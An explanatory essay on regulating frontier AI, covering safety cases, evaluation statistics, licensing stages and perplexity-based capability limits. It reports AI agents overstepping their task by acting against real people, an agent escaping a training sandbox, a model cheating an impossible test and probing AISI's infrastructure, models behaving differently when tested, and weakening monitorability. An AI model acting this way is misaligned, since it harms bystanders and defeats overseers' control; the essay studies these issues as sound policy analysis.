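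Max Tegmark used drug approval as his model for AI regulation. Like AI developers, drug companies have to make a product before they can show that it is safe. The law lets them test it first on a few dozen volunteers, so a toxic drug harms few people.

A small trial of an AI system may not keep the harm small, as Carpenter and Ezell warned. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found this out while testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task.

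AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing.

OpenAI had trouble even earlier in the process. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. A rule that applied only to model releases would not have covered either incident.

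Ball could fairly argue that both organizations learned something they could not have learned through analysis alone, and that they had time to fix the problems. Tegmark worries about a system so capable that nobody could fix anything after its first escape. These incidents can't settle which of them is right about superintelligence, but they show that testing needs its own safety rules.

### Safety cases

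Tegmark said that companies should present a safety case, which is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The company writes the case, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

Tegmark's example was a nuclear reactor. Before building one, he said, a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. (The American regulator treats a figure of about that size as a goal, not a legal limit.) Nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to check, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If the main cooling system fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails to start one time in 100, the reactor will lose both about once in

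100 × 100 = 10,000

years. This assumes that the failures are independent. If one flood could knock out both systems, the real risk might be much higher.

Ball made a related point about airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration checks positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard. It doesn't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash, because nobody can prove a negative. Ball asked what the equivalent positive statements would be for something as general as an AI model.

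It is hard to say whether an AI developer could meet the condition, because a model's abilities come from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and engineers can't look up the failure rate of each part. A developer can instead argue that its model is too weak to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. The first claim is the easiest to show, but nobody could make it about superintelligence.

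Some developers already use part of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes company frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make and use a biological weapon. The frameworks also tie decisions about development and release to test results. But a company that writes its own framework also judges whether it has complied with it.

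Tegmark thinks the evidence would improve quickly if the law required it. He estimated that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials and safety because they can't sell anything without them. That is a reasonable argument for requiring safety cases. But AI developers would have to invent some of the methods as well as pay for them, whereas drug companies already knew how to run a trial.

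### What testers examine, and what a pass means

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas AISI examined in two years of testing: hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards, and influence on people. AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department gave the center that name in 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Ball, who worked in the White House at the time, said the new name reflected the goal of producing technical standards, which he thinks take practical experience to get right.

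The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to test whether a model helps people with biological weapons. Novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Testers measure how much more often the people with the model succeed.

Imagine that 30 novices use the model and all of them fail. If the model really let 10% of novices succeed, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be

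0.9^30 ≈ 0.04,

so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. But if the rate were 5%, the chance would be

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. The testers therefore can't rule out a rate of 5%, at which 1,000 novices who tried would succeed about 50 times.

A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, because one clear case of a model helping with an attack shows that it can. A model that repeatedly fails to help may still be capable of it if the testers stopped too soon or asked in the wrong way.

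Whether a developer could meet the condition also depends on how strong its safeguards must be. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that by December 2025, AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. A developer might therefore have met a requirement that safeguards withstand experts for at least an hour, but none of the tested systems would have met a requirement that safeguards be unbreakable.

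It is harder to test whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. But frontier models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. The experts disagreed about how much testers can learn from "honeypots", staged situations meant to bring out bad behavior before release.

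A model can also cheat on a test of its abilities. AISI built a monitor to count such attempts but treats the count as a minimum, since the monitor may miss some. In one case, AISI accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

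### The December report on monitoring

A developer that can't show that its model will always behave may still be able to show that it would catch misbehavior. Companies often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the first model's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. The monitor can then block an action before it causes harm.

This kind of safeguard is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracked that let monitors catch frontier models misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), bases this on tests the institute ran before models were deployed.

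If the trend continues, a safety case that relies on monitoring could be sound for one model and fail for the next, even if the developer hasn't changed its monitors. This is a reason to license models individually, because a regulator could check each new one. A legislature that lifted a ban because monitoring worked in 2026 might have to impose it again in 2028. But a ban that stopped developers from training more capable models would give researchers time to improve monitoring before they needed it for models that are harder to monitor.

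### Permission to train, to use and to release

A law can require permission at any of three points in a model's life. Requiring it earlier can prevent more harm, but less evidence is available then.

| Permission needed for | Evidence available by then | What could go wrong before then |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's plans and tests of earlier models | Nothing involving the new model, which doesn't exist |
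| Internal use | Tests of the new model in isolation | An escape during training or testing |
| Release | Tests, plus experience of using the model inside the company | An escape, theft, misuse by insiders, or use of the model to build a stronger one |

A ban on training would prevent superintelligence from being built, but its supporters would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems to decide whether lifting the ban was safe. Researchers could examine the finished system under a ban on release, but such a ban would do little about the danger that worries Tegmark most, because a company could lose control of a model it had not released.

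A license can cover training or release, and the choice determines when a regulator can intervene. If a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally for eight months and applies to release it in September, a regulator that controls only release cannot refuse until September. By then the developer may have used the model for months to help build its successor. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address this. A regulator that licenses training can refuse before the developer spends money on training, but it has to decide mostly based on plans.

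Tegmark compares using AI to build better AI with gain-of-function research, and asks why only the biological research should need advance approval. The comparison fits the internal stage well, because in both cases the danger can arise inside a laboratory with no product on sale. It describes American law less well, because the strictest US rules on gain-of-function research are conditions on federal funding.

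Rules on AI development also need to define development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much computing power AI companies spend on making models more capable. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would exclude some safety research and product work so that companies could put their remaining computing power to good use. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A company near its limit would have good reason to describe its next project as safety research, whether the limit came from a ban or a license.

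### OpenAI's moving limits

If researchers can test only systems that already exist, a government could let developers advance in small steps and examine each new system before allowing the next. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a similar approach, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

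Each limit would be a small conditional ban. This makes Ball's problem easier to manage, because researchers could study a system only slightly stronger than those they already knew how to control. The NIH rules on recombinant DNA loosened in a similar way, although NIH started with strict precautions and found it needed fewer.

But as Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is also unclear whether the limits would rise for everyone at once. If one company's better monitoring raised the limit for all its competitors, each would be tempted to let another do the work, as Brill did with Arden's boiler test. If each company had to show its own safeguards, the arrangement would be close to licensing, but no one would be responsible for issuing the licenses.

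If monitoring is already getting harder, as AISI's findings suggest, the first limit might have to be close to the most capable models that companies have now. OpenAI wants shared rules because, it says, its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". That is also a reason to expect companies to argue for a high first limit.

### Perplexity

A capability limit needs a measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better.

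For example, a model reads "To make tea, first" and then has to predict the next three words, which turn out to be "boil the water". It had given "boil" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "water" 1/4. Multiplying these gives

1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64.

The perplexity is the cube root of 64, because there were three words:

64^(1/3) = 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. In practice, they test models on a very large amount of text that the models haven't seen, and they count pieces of words instead of whole words.

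Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in the measure have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for good results. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would push companies toward more reinforcement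 learning, which has its own safety problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic's reply also warns that companies could use the time to find better ways of training models.

The figures that *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) takes from Kaplan's article support the first of these complaints. They compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with the models' scores on a general capability index. The last column applies a hypothetical rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89.

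| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under the hypothetical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Forbidden |

The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notices the same thing over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, although pretraining has improved a great deal since then. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to 2025.

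A perplexity limit might still slow things down. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's normal progress would take

1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

years under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit left them no other way to improve.

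A company under such a limit would want its model to score badly, which makes the measure easy to game in principle. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it satisfies any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they might need to read the company's training code and data, and even train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

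Larsen and colleagues also worry that if companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, capabilities could jump when the limit rises or when one company breaks it. That would defeat the purpose of small steps, and it is a problem for any ban that doesn't restrict research.

Even so, they support the proposal as one part of a larger system, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number. Pachocki had acknowledged several of the problems, including progress outside pretraining, and suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity.

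Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify them. This covers more of what matters, but it depends on tests that are becoming harder to do well. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

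Whichever measure a regulator chose, it would still not know where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent supporter of halting AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A government could therefore verify that a developer had stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit was low enough.

### Who could certify a scientific consensus

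A developer could submit a safety case or a test score for its own model, but it couldn't produce the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. Somebody else would have to decide when that consensus existed.

The closest existing model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary of each main report line by line. In 1995 the panel found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said human activity was likely the main cause of recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

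An official body can certify a consensus and attach a rough probability to it. The IPCC, for example, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. But a government using such a scale to decide whether to lift a ban would have to choose a threshold, and requiring 90% confidence that superintelligence was safe would allow up to a 10% chance that it wasn't. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction enough to justify a halt.

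An AI panel would also have a harder question. Climate scientists could measure warming that had already happened, whereas AI scientists would have to predict how an unbuilt system would behave. The IPCC's main reports come out every five to eight years, by which time the evidence about AI could be badly out of date. Governments could ask for a faster report. In 2015 they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and it did so in 2018. A law could similarly require an AI panel to answer a specific question by a set date, so that the panel would have something like a duty to developers to decide.

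Choosing the panel's members would also be difficult. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. If the panel excluded them, it would lose knowledge that may not exist anywhere else, but their membership would give opponents a reason to reject its findings. Line-by-line approval also lets a few determined governments delay or weaken a conclusion, which would matter more if that conclusion could end a ban.

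A panel that met now would probably report disagreement. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about honeypots, about whether watching and controlling what models do would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether models trained to be honest would stay honest in real use. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, that much disagreement would keep the ban in place for everyone.
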